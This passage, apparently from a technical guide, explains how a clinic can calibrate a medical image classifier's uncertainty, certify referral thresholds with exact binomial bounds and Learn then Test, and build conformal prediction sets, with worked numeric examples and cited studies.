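Majority votes are a bad target for calibration, as the simulated 70-to-30 example showed. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that fitting to votes makes the temperature too low, and that this error does not shrink, and typically grows, as experts disagree more. They propose fitting to the label of one randomly chosen expert for each image instead. Over many images with a 70-to-30 split, about 70% of these labels will be melanoma, so the fitted temperature reflects the disagreement.

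The test used about 25,000 skin images in eight categories, with nine simulated dermatologists per image who agreed with the consensus 75% of the time on average. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of two networks, measured against the simulated dermatologists.

| Labels used to fit the temperature | EfficientNet: temperature | EfficientNet: ECE | Vision transformer: temperature | Vision transformer: ECE |
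| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | – | 25.9% | – | 21.3% |
| Majority vote | 1.77 | 18.7% | 1.23 | 17.0% |
| One reader per image | 4.51 | 10.1% | 2.77 | 7.5% |
| Vote, softened using the model's own confidence | 4.30 | 9.3% | 3.98 | 15.5% |

The method in the last row is for developers who have only voted labels. It moves some probability from the voted label to the others, according to how unsure the model is on average. It worked well for one network but set the temperature too high for the other.

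A more flexible correction didn't help when the target was wrong. Dirichlet calibration, which fits 72 parameters, had an ECE of 20.0% on the first network when fitted to votes, slightly worse than a single temperature. The error of ordinary temperature scaling also stayed flat as more votes were added to the calibration set. Isotonic regression reached an ECE of 1.8% when fitted to the readers' full spread of labels on several thousand calibration images.

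These skin results depend on how Tao and colleagues simulated the disagreement. Each simulated reader's errors depended only on the diagnosis, so the readers disagreed as much about an obvious melanoma as about a borderline one. But the remedy also worked on everyday photographs with about 51 real human labels each. With one label per image, it cut the ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%, and about 250 calibration images were enough to bring the ECE below 2%.

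A clinic without biopsies could therefore send each of its 200 calibration images to one expert picked at random. This would take 200 readings instead of the 600 needed for a three-expert vote. The clinic would need to label the test images the same way, because the corrected model would look underconfident against majority votes on images where experts disagree.

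## Setting a referral threshold with an upper bound on errors

Once a clinic has an uncertainty score, it needs a threshold above which it refers an image to a doctor. It can choose the threshold based on how harmful errors would be and how much time doctors have to read images. It can then use labelled patients to check whether the error rate among the cases it does not refer is low enough, though 200 patients are only enough to rule out fairly high error rates.

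### Costs and reading capacity

If the clinic can put a price on a wrong diagnosis and on a doctor's reading, the threshold follows from the two prices. Let $u$ be the calibrated probability that the classifier's diagnosis is wrong. Accepting the diagnosis costs $u\,c_{\text{wrong}}$ on average. Referring costs $c_{\text{read}}$ if the doctor is always right, so the clinic should refer when

$$u > \frac{c_{\text{read}}}{c_{\text{wrong}}}$$

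If doctors misdiagnose a share $h$ of such images, the clinic should add $h$ to the right-hand side.

A missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm, so the two labels need different thresholds. Suppose a reading has a loss of 1, a false alarm 10 and a missed disease 200. The clinic should then accept "healthy" only if the probability of disease is below 1/200, or 0.5%, and "diseased" only if that probability is above 90%.

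This rule is hard to use in practice. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* sets a target error rate instead of costs because meaningful costs are hard to work out in many applications. The rule also needs accurate probabilities, and 200 calibration patients are too few to tell whether a stated probability of 0.5% is really 0.5% or 2%.

The choice of score can also change when some errors are more harmful than others. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared ten referral policies. A score based on the model's uncertainty about the most dangerous classes had the lowest area under the curve for missed dangerous cases. Its area for all errors was slightly worse than entropy's, at 0.143 against 0.127, but many clinics would accept that difference to miss fewer dangerous cases.

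Setting the threshold to match reading capacity is easier because it requires no labels. If 1,000 images arrive each week and doctors can read 250, the clinic can set the threshold at the score that a quarter of recent images exceed. With only 200 recent images, the true share above that score could be from about 19% to 31%, which means about 190 to 310 readings a week. Using 2,000 unlabelled images narrows this to about 230 to 270.

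Defining the threshold by this share is safer than picking a round number. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), a study of glaucoma on retinal photographs, some networks gave uncertainty values so close to zero that the referral rate was very sensitive to the threshold.

Each additional reading by a doctor usually catches fewer errors than the one before. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* reports that accuracy on the accepted images rose from 89.7% with no referral to 93.2% when the most uncertain 10% went to a doctor and 95.1% at 20%. Per 100 images, accepted errors fell from 10.3 to 6.1 and then to 3.9, so the first ten readings removed about four errors and the next ten about two. A clinic with spare capacity can decide whether the second ten are worth the doctor's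 time.

### Why a threshold that looks safe often fails

Suppose the clinic sorts its 200 calibration patients by uncertainty and picks the loosest threshold with an error rate of at most 2%. This threshold accepts 150 patients, 3 of whom are misdiagnosed. The true error rate at this threshold could easily be higher than 2%. If it were 4%, the clinic would still see 3 or fewer errors about one time in seven.

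Searching for a threshold makes this worse, as choosing one on the test data does, because the loosest threshold that passes is often one where the clinic's sample happened to contain unusually few errors.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how often a threshold exceeds its error limit on new data, using models that answer questions about medical images. They chose the loosest threshold with at most 20% errors on the calibration questions. On new questions, the error rate exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases (53%). With a 10% limit, the error rate was too high in 350 of 514 cases. A fixed cut-off of 0.8 on the confidence score, which uses no labels, exceeded the 20% limit in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers, with error rates of up to 72%.

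### The exact binomial bound

A bound on the error rate must allow for luck. Suppose a threshold accepts $m$ calibration patients and $k$ of the diagnoses are wrong. If the true error rate is $r$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} r^j (1-r)^{m-j}$$

With 150 accepted patients and 3 errors, this gives:

| True error rate | Chance of 3 errors or fewer in 150 |
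| --- | --- |
| 2% | 65% |
| 3% | 34% |
| 4% | 15% |
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 6% | 1.9% |
| 7% | 0.6% |

The chance of seeing so few errors keeps falling as the true error rate rises. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate at which this chance reaches 5%. Here, that rate is 5.1%, so the clinic observed an error rate of 2% but can claim only that the true rate is below about 5%.

The claim is right at least 95% of the time, because the bound can fall below the true rate only when the sample contains so few errors that the chance of seeing that few or fewer was less than 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same limit for the side effects of new treatments and traces it to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. Software usually computes it as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $m-k$, where $\delta$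 is the allowed chance of being wrong. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 147) returns 0.051.

The number of patients the clinic accepted, 150, depends on who was in the sample, but the bound is still valid. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* shows that the bound holds for every possible number of accepted cases and therefore also on average over them.

With no errors, only the first term remains, so $(1-r)^m = 0.05$ and $r = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$, as in the earlier formula. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to $3/m$, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. For 150 error-free cases, the rule gives 2.0%, the same as the exact formula, but for eight it gives 37.5% instead of 31%.

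The next table shows how many accepted cases the clinic needs before the 95% bound drops to a given limit.

| Errors among accepted cases | Limit of 5% | Limit of 2% | Limit of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 | 773 |

With 3 errors in 150 cases, the clinic just misses the 5% limit. It would have needed 153 cases with the same number of errors. Certifying a 1% error rate takes 299 accepted cases with no errors, more than the clinic's whole calibration set. Strict limits are easier to meet with many labels and an accurate network. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* guaranteed a 1% error rate while accepting 78% of the everyday photographs in a ten-class collection, using about 5,000 labelled photographs to set the threshold and a network that was already 93.5% accurate.

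### Trying several thresholds

The 5.1% bound is valid for one threshold that the clinic fixed before looking at the labels. If the clinic tries ten thresholds and keeps the best, each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong may be much higher. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% by the number of thresholds. Each of the ten bounds then has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. For 150 accepted patients with 3 errors, this raises the bound from 5.1% to 7.1%.

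The count must include everything the clinic tried. *ShiftGuard* counts every combination of uncertainty score, threshold and number of calibration labels. It picks the passing rule that accepted the most calibration images. If none passes, it returns "not certified" and reports the error rate as undefined, since an error rate of zero on zero accepted images would look like a success.

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) developed a general procedure for this problem that works with any model and many measures of error. The developer first lists the candidate thresholds and, for each one, uses the labelled cases to compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its true error rate is above the limit $\alpha$. For a limit on the error rate among accepted cases, the p-value is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors among $m$ accepted cases if the true rate were exactly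 $\alpha$. The developer then certifies the thresholds whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every certified threshold meets the limit, so the developer can pick any of them, even by using the same data.

Bonferroni is one correction, but it ignores the natural order of the thresholds when there is one. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the threshold most likely to be safe and moves to looser ones, testing each at the full 5% level and stopping at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

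The table applies this to the clinic's 200 patients with a 5% limit.

| Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 0 | 0% | 0.017 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.037 |
| 125 | 2 | 1.6% | 0.048 |
| 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 0.055 |
| 175 | 9 | 5.1% | 0.62 |

Bonferroni would require a p-value of 0.01 or less, so the clinic could not certify any threshold. With fixed-sequence testing, the first three thresholds pass, and the clinic stops when the fourth fails. It can then accept 125 of 200 patients under a 5% limit.

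The clinic must choose the order and the starting point before it sees the labels. If it had started with a very strict threshold accepting 50 patients, the p-value would have been 0.077 even with no errors, and the test would have stopped without certifying any threshold. For a 5% limit, the first threshold should accept well over 59 cases.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* instead saves tests by halving the range of thresholds at each step, so 200 cases require eight tests. However, its proof assumes that each tested threshold is fixed in advance, while the search picks thresholds from the labelled cases. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem if the clinic takes its candidate thresholds from unlabelled images.

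The clinic can instead choose the threshold freely on the calibration patients and compute the bound once, on the 200 test patients. No correction is needed because the bound is computed for only one threshold. However, the clinic gets only one attempt with those test patients.

Some newer methods give a weaker guarantee. *LEC* (2025) keeps the chance that an accepted case is wrong below the limit on average across the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. A clinic has only one calibration set, which could produce too loose a threshold even when the average is within the limit. The 95% guarantee limits how often that happens, so it is the better choice for a clinic that will set its threshold once and use it for a year. For eye disease and brain tumours, Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* also controls an average, the expected share of wrong calls among patients selected for action.

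### Bounding missed disease

The error rate among accepted patients can be low even when the rate of missed disease is high. Suppose all three errors among the clinic's 150 accepted patients are diseased people whom the classifier called healthy. The error rate is 2%, but the clinic has 40 diseased patients, so it has missed 7.5% of them without a doctor's review. The 95% upper bound on this rate is about 18%, compared with 5.1% for the error rate.

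The number of diseased patients determines how tight this bound can be. The table gives the bound on the share of diseased patients whom the system confidently calls healthy and doesn't refer.

| Confident misses among 40 diseased patients | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 18.3% |

Even with no confident misses, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, and the 160 healthy patients don't lower that limit. Carter and Woolson repeat a warning from 1981 that seeing no false negatives in a small sample can make people unreasonably optimistic about a diagnostic test. To show that the system confidently misses fewer than 1% of diseased patients, the clinic would need 299 diseased patients with no confident misses. Finding that many would mean labelling about 1,500 patients if 20% have the disease, or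 about 7,500 if 4% do.

A clinic can require both limits at once by computing a p-value for each and using the larger one, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. Suppose the clinic wants errors in fewer than 5% of accepted patients and confident misses in fewer than 10% of diseased patients. It then can't certify any threshold at which the classifier confidently misses even one of the 40 diseased patients. In the earlier example, the threshold that accepts 125 patients would pass only if both of its errors were false alarms.

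### What local labels can buy

Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked how a hospital should use a limited number of labels. They tested five general-purpose models on three visual question answering benchmarks, so their numbers don't apply directly to image classifiers. They used Learn-then-Test to try to certify error limits of 20%, 10% and 5% at 95% confidence. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct.

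A hospital in this position can take a confidence score trained on everyday photographs and use all of the hospital's labels to certify a threshold, or it can retrain the score on half of the labels and certify a threshold with the other half. The retrained score may rank the errors better, but retraining leaves fewer labels for the bound. The scores in the table come from small networks that use the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. The last two columns give the share of answers that the hospital could accept under a 20% error limit.

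| Benchmark and model | Labels | Threshold only | Retrained score and threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLAKE (radiology), all five models | 1,000 | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench (mixed images), all five models | 2,500 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology), all five models | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |
| SLAKE, InternVL3.5-14B | 1,000 | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| SLAKE, Qwen3-VL-8B | 500 | 48.7% | 5.1% |
| SLAKE, Gemma-3-27B | 1,000 | 49.6% | 35.8% |

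Retraining helped most when the original score worked badly on medical images. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-27B, the original score separated right answers from wrong ones well, and the loss from halving the labels available to set the threshold outweighed the gain from retraining. Across all five models together, no method certified anything with 250 labels or fewer. An uneven split sometimes helped when labels were few. With 500 labels on SLAKE, retraining on a quarter of them certified 14.5% of answers on average and succeeded in four of five random draws, compared with 9.8% and two draws for an even split.

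Good ranking did not guarantee a useful threshold. On GMAI-MMBench, two scores detected errors almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.627 and 0.625, but 2.1% of answers could be certified with the first and 7.1% with the second. Certification depends on how many errors there are among the most confident answers, which AUROC doesn't measure.

The certified thresholds met their guarantee. For single models, the error rate on new questions exceeded the 20% limit in only 1 of 210 cases, where it was 20.3%. At a 10% limit, thresholds could be certified for some single models but not for the five models together. At a 5% limit, no threshold could be certified in any of 462 attempts.

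Part of the reason is that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried 100 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction and used a bound slightly looser than the exact one. For a single model, certifying an error rate of at most 5% this way takes at least 168 accepted answers without an error. When only 500 labels are left for setting the threshold, the most confident third of the answers must all be correct. The models were also often wrong, with an average accuracy of 61% on SLAKE and 40% on PATH-VQA.

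A clinic whose classifier is right 90% of the time meets a 20% error limit without referring anyone. It could also test five thresholds in a fixed order instead of testing 100 thresholds. It would still have to choose between using its labels to improve the score and using them to tighten the bound. With 200 calibration patients and a score that already ranks errors reasonably well, tightening the bound is probably the better use.

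### Several images per patient

The binomial bound assumes that cases are independent, but images of the same patient are not, because whatever causes an error in one image is likely to be present in the others. Suppose the 150 accepted images come from 50 patients with three images each, and the three errors are all images of one patient. Counting images gives 3 errors in 150 and a bound of 5.1%. If the classifier always gets a patient's images all right or all wrong, there is effectively 1 error in 50 independent cases, and the bound is 9.1%.

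In a pooled test by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, five models answered each question. When the researchers treated the five answers as independent, they could certify 26.9% of the SLAKE answers using one score, compared with 6.0% when they counted questions. The larger figure was not valid, and the error rate on new questions at its threshold was 20.9%, above the 20% limit.

SLAKE's questions are also clustered by image, with 2,094 questions about only 180 images. A certificate based on questions holds for new questions about the same images, but a hospital needs one that holds for new images. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted images instead, none of the scores used without retraining certified anything on SLAKE. The best retrained score certified 30.6%, down from 37.6% when they counted questions.

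The simplest remedy for a clinic is to define acceptance and error per patient. It might accept a patient only if every image scores below the threshold, and count one error if the final diagnosis is wrong. It could also calibrate on one random image per patient, but the bound then applies to the error rate on a single random image, not on the patient's overall diagnosis. Either way, $m$ in the formula is the number of patients.

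### When referral helps some patients more than others

A bound on the overall error rate doesn't limit the error rate in any particular group of patients. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that a threshold can keep the error rate well below the limit in the majority group while the rate in a minority group exceeds it. Referral can also widen an existing gap between groups, as in this invented example.

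| | Main group | Small group | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong before referral | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 120 (12%) |
| Accepted | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong among accepted | 20 (2.8%) | 26 (32.5%) | 46 (5.8%) |

The clinic refers a fifth of each group, which halves the overall error rate. In the small group, though, the classifier makes most of its errors with high confidence. Its predictions for the referred patients in that group are correct more often than its predictions for the others, so referral raises the error rate among the predictions the clinic accepts there.

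Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five image and text datasets. One contained about 157,000 chest X-rays labelled for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Doctors often treat effusion with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube. It then does badly on patients who have effusion but no tube or other device, who may still be undiagnosed. As the network referred more cases, its average accuracy rose, but accuracy in its worst group rose only a little at some thresholds and fell at others. On celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell steadily.

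Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them across groups at random. The worst group did worse with the real model than with this reference. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to the softmax score, so a different uncertainty score may not help. Referral did improve accuracy in each group when the models were trained with a method that aims for similar accuracy in every group. This method needs group labels during training, which a clinic can't supply for a shortcut it hasn't noticed.

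*FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that letting a model abstain sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the gap between groups in how often it gave a positive prediction. Abstaining at random had much the same effect. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) proposes also rejecting confident predictions that look unfair compared with the labels of similar cases. Its method reverses predictions that look both unfair and uncertain, but a clinic should not reverse a diagnosis this way when it could ask a doctor instead.

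Referrals may also be more common in some groups than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so their members get the model's answer less often. This may protect them from errors but also make them wait longer. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve, and recommend reporting results separately for each group.

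A clinic can set a separate threshold for each group if it has enough labels. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) tested prediction sets for diabetic eye disease. A single threshold left a risk of 0.208 among severe cases, and separate thresholds cut it to 0.036. Severity is part of the diagnosis, so a clinic has to group incoming patients by something it knows beforehand, such as age or scanner. Each group needs its own 59 error-free cases for a 5% limit, or 72 if the clinic wants to be 95% sure about two groups at once. If only 20 of the 150 accepted patients belong to a group, the bound for that group is 14% even if the classifier diagnosed all 20 correctly. Until the clinic has more labels from such a group, a doctor should read all of that group's images.

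## Building prediction sets that contain the true diagnosis at a stated rate

A prediction set lists the diagnoses that remain plausible for an image, such as "melanoma or mole", whereas a referral threshold leaves the doctor with either one diagnosis from the classifier or none. Developers usually build these sets with split conformal prediction, which lets a clinic choose how often the set should contain the true diagnosis. The method works with any classifier, however inaccurate, but the guaranteed rate is an average over patients and calibration sets. With few labels, the rate at one clinic can be well below that average.

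### Building a set for one photograph

Suppose a skin clinic has a classifier for seven diagnoses and 200 labelled calibration photographs, one per patient, all held out from training. The clinic wants prediction sets that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time, so the allowed miss rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes how to build such sets.

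The clinic first gives each calibration photograph a score that is high when the classifier gave the true diagnosis a low probability:

$$s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

A melanoma to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.67 scores 0.33. The clinic then sorts the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in place

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 200 cases, $201 \times 0.9 = 180.9$, so the clinic takes the 181st score. Suppose this score, $\hat{q}$, is 0.85. The prediction set for a new photograph contains every diagnosis that would score at most $\hat{q}$ if it were the true one:

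$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

Here, that means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score if true | In the set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Mole | 0.31 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Harmless keratosis | 0.16 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.04 | 0.96 | No |
| Actinic keratosis | 0.02 | 0.98 | No |
| Vascular lesion | 0.005 | 0.995 | No |
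| Dermatofibroma | 0.005 | 0.995 | No |

A clearer photograph, with a probability of 0.93 for a mole, would have a prediction set containing only that diagnosis. If no diagnosis reached 0.15, the set would be empty, and the clinic should refer the patient.

The 90% comes from counting places. If the new patient and the 200 calibration patients are exchangeable, the new patient's score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to land in any of the 201 places when all the scores are sorted together. The set contains the true diagnosis if that score lands in the first 181 places, which has a probability of 181/201, or 90.05%. In general, if no two scores tie,

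$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Exchangeability fails if the network trained on the calibration photographs, because their scores would be lower than those of new patients' photographs. It also fails if the clinic switches to a different camera, or if it treats several photographs of one patient as separate cases.

The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. In the retinal benchmark, Jebeli and colleagues found that sets taken directly from the scores of the model trained with focal loss contained the true label at most 0.2% of the time, and that conformal prediction brought coverage close to the target. A poor classifier produces larger sets. If its scores were random, each set would be a random selection of diagnoses, large enough to include the true one 90% of the time.

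The score above gives the shortest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that these sets tend to miss the true label too often in hard groups of patients and too rarely in easy ones. A common alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities from the most likely diagnosis down to the true one. For the photograph in the table, the score would be 0.46 for melanoma, 0.77 for a mole and 0.93 for a keratosis. The other steps are almost the same.

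### Good and bad luck with the calibration set

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the clinic might have drawn. In practice, the clinic draws one and may use it for years. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, studied the set coverage that results from a single calibration set. If no scores tie, the true set coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to a beta distribution:

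$$\text{set coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n + 1 - l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With 10 calibration cases and a 90% target, $l$ is 1, and the chance that set coverage is below $x$ is $x^{10}$. The chance that it is below 85% is therefore $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. The table gives the same calculation for larger calibration sets.

| Calibration cases | Average set coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of set coverage below 85% | Set coverage in the unluckiest 1 in 20 |
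| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% | Below 74% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% | Below 83% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% | Below 86% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | Almost none | Below 88% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically gives a set coverage between 88% and 92%.

The experiment in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* matches this theory closely. Kladny and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue in nine classes. They split some of the remaining images into many small calibration sets and used the rest to measure the coverage each one gave. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theory predicts, but 19% of the 10-case calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% the formula predicts. They argue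 that the standard guarantee describes a clinic that recalibrates with fresh labels before each round of patients, so it does not show that small calibration sets are safe, though people often cite it that way.

With fewer than nine cases, the method can't rule out any diagnosis at a 90% target. For example, with eight cases, $k$ is 9 but there are only eight scores, so every set must contain every diagnosis. A 95% target needs at least 19 cases.

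If the clinic checks its prediction sets on 200 test patients, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 2 points around the true set coverage. Combined with the 2 points from calibration, the total standard deviation is about 3 points. A clinic that measures 86% instead of 90% therefore has little evidence that its software or assumptions are wrong, although its true set coverage may well be below the target.

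### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

The clinic can insure against an unlucky calibration set by taking a higher score than the 181st. Vovk showed how high it must go. If the clinic wants to be 95% confident that its true set coverage is at least 90%, it can leave $j$ calibration scores above the threshold only if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j} \binom{n}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

This is the same binomial calculation as for the error rate among accepted patients, except that it counts sets that miss the true diagnosis instead of wrong answers. For 200 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the sum is 0.032 for $j = 12$ and 0.057 for $j = 13$, so the clinic takes the 188th score.

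| Calibration cases | Standard choice | Choice for 95% confidence | Average set coverage with that choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10th score | Every diagnosis | 100% |
| 29 | 27th | 29th | 96.7% |
| 50 | 46th | 49th | 96.1% |
| 200 | 181st | 188th | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 916th | 91.5% |

The extra coverage comes from including more diagnoses in the prediction sets. The smallest usable calibration set also grows, from 9 to 29 cases for a 90% target and from 19 to 59 for a 95% target.

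Kladny and colleagues consider this type of guarantee useful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for a 90% target, since a clinic with 200 cases has to move its threshold up only seven places in the ranked calibration scores. Their objection is stronger for strict targets such as 99%, which requires at least 299 cases at 95% confidence. With 299 cases, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one badly misread or mislabelled photograph could make nearly every list useless.

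Recent work has turned the calculation into ready-made procedures. The Small-Sample Beta Correction in Zwart's *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) takes the desired set coverage and confidence and finds the least strict threshold that meets both. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, provide open software with a similar guarantee for engineering models, where data about one part of an aircraft may be as scarce as images of a rare disease.

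A simpler formula is easier to use but needs more labels to give the same guarantee. It limits the chance that set coverage falls more than $\gamma$ below the target to at most $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$ (Colombo, 2026, *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*). With 200 cases and the standard 181st score, the formula shows with 95% confidence only that set coverage is above 81%, whereas the exact calculation gives 86%.

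### Which patients the sets miss

None of these guarantees applies to an individual patient. Vovk proved that a method can't guarantee 90% coverage for every possible image unless its sets include nearly every diagnosis. When the same exact image has essentially no chance of recurring, each diagnosis must appear in the set at least 90% of the time, so with seven diagnoses the average set would contain at least 6.3 of them. Colombo derives a weaker guarantee that holds for any valid conformal method. With a 90% target, at least 80% of patients have at least a 50% chance that their set contains the true diagnosis.

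The misses can also cluster in certain diseases. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, built adaptive prediction sets for photographs of seven skin conditions. They trained five networks, which were right about 78% of the time, and calibrated each one on ten random draws of 500 images. Across all classes together, the sets met the coverage target. Sets for moles, the most common class, contained the true diagnosis more often than required, but sets for the other six classes contained it less often, including those for melanoma, where a clinic would want higher coverage than for moles.

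Class-conditional conformal prediction fixes this by giving each diagnosis its own threshold. The clinic sorts the calibration cases by true diagnosis and calculates $\hat{q}_y$ from the cases with diagnosis $y$ alone. It doesn't know a new patient's diagnosis, so it tests each one against that diagnosis's own threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat{q}_y \,\}$$

If the melanoma threshold is 0.97, the set includes melanoma whenever its predicted probability is at least 3%. Sets for true melanomas then contain melanoma at least 90% of the time on average, but many harmless moles also have melanoma in their sets.

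Each diagnosis now needs its own calibration cases. A clinic with only seven dermatofibromas, as in Xu and colleagues' validation set, would have fewer than the nine needed for a 90% target and would have to include dermatofibroma on every patient's list. Adding patient groups multiplies the requirement. Seven diagnoses, two sexes and three ranges of skin tone make 42 combinations, which need at least 378 cases to set any thresholds and 8,400 to keep the standard deviation of coverage to 2 points in each. Mehrtens and colleagues note that a developer with that many labels might do better to improve the classifier.

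In the two-diagnosis clinic with 1,000 patients, the calibration set has 160 healthy patients and 40 diseased ones. The standard deviation of set coverage is 2.3 points for the healthy and 4.6 points for the diseased. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of diseased patients get a set that includes the disease, the clinic must use the highest of the 40 diseased patients' scores as the threshold. Using the second-highest would raise the upper bound on the miss rate to 11%.

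### When the hospital or the disease frequency changes

Mehrtens and colleagues also tested prediction sets when calibration and test cases came from different medical centres. Their networks, trained on slides from three centres to classify small lymph-node image tiles as tumour or normal tissue, were about 97.6% accurate on new tiles from those centres. After calibration on 1,000 tiles from the same centres, the sets reached the target rate for containing the true label there, but missed it on tiles from two other centres. Recalibrating on 1,000 tiles from the new centres restored the target rate without changing the networks.

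Changing only the mix of labels, by resampling tiles from the original centres, also made set coverage miss its target. This happens because coverage differs between diagnoses. Suppose a clinic's sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of moles and 70% of other lesions. If 80% of lesions are moles, overall coverage is 90%. At a clinic where only half are moles, it falls to 82.5%, even though the images of each diagnosis look the same.

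A developer who knows the new disease frequencies, for example from recent patient records, can weight the calibration cases to match them. Class-conditional sets don't need this correction. If they contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients with each disease, they do so for any mix of diseases, as long as each disease still looks the same in the images. If a new scanner changes the images, the 90% rate may no longer hold.

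### Two diagnoses and single-label sets

With two diagnoses, a set can contain only one, the other, both or neither. A list of "disease or no disease" tells a doctor nothing except that the model is unsure, which an uncertainty score already does. Mehrtens and colleagues use an example like this one to show how little set coverage reveals:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, correct | 80% | 0% |
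| Both diagnoses | 10% | 90% |
| One diagnosis, wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Set coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the set has one diagnosis | 89% | 0% |

Including more diagnoses in a prediction set doesn't always make it more useful. Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, and found that most sets contained conditions of both kinds.

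A coverage target below the classifier's accuracy causes a different problem. If a two-class model is right 97.6% of the time and the clinic asks for 90% set coverage with the simple score, then $\hat{q}$ is below 0.5. No set can then contain both diagnoses, and some sets are empty even though the model's answer was right, because correct answers have to be discarded to bring coverage down to 90%.

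Some developers, as in a study of prostate biopsies, accept a diagnosis only when it is the only one in the prediction set. Mehrtens and colleagues call this a misuse of the method, because it doesn't control how often single-label sets are right. In their test on skin images, these sets contained the true diagnosis more often than the target rate, but only because the network's confident predictions were usually right. A clinic could get the same benefit directly from the softmax score. If it needs to limit errors among accepted cases, it should certify a threshold for that purpose, for example with Learn then Test.

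Zwart recommends an audit for clinics that still want two-class prediction sets. The clinic fixes its thresholds using the calibration data, then builds prediction sets for separate labelled cases and counts how many fall into each row of a table like the one above, split by true diagnosis. The usual binomial bounds apply to any rate the clinic decided in advance to measure, such as the share of diseased patients whose set contains only "healthy".

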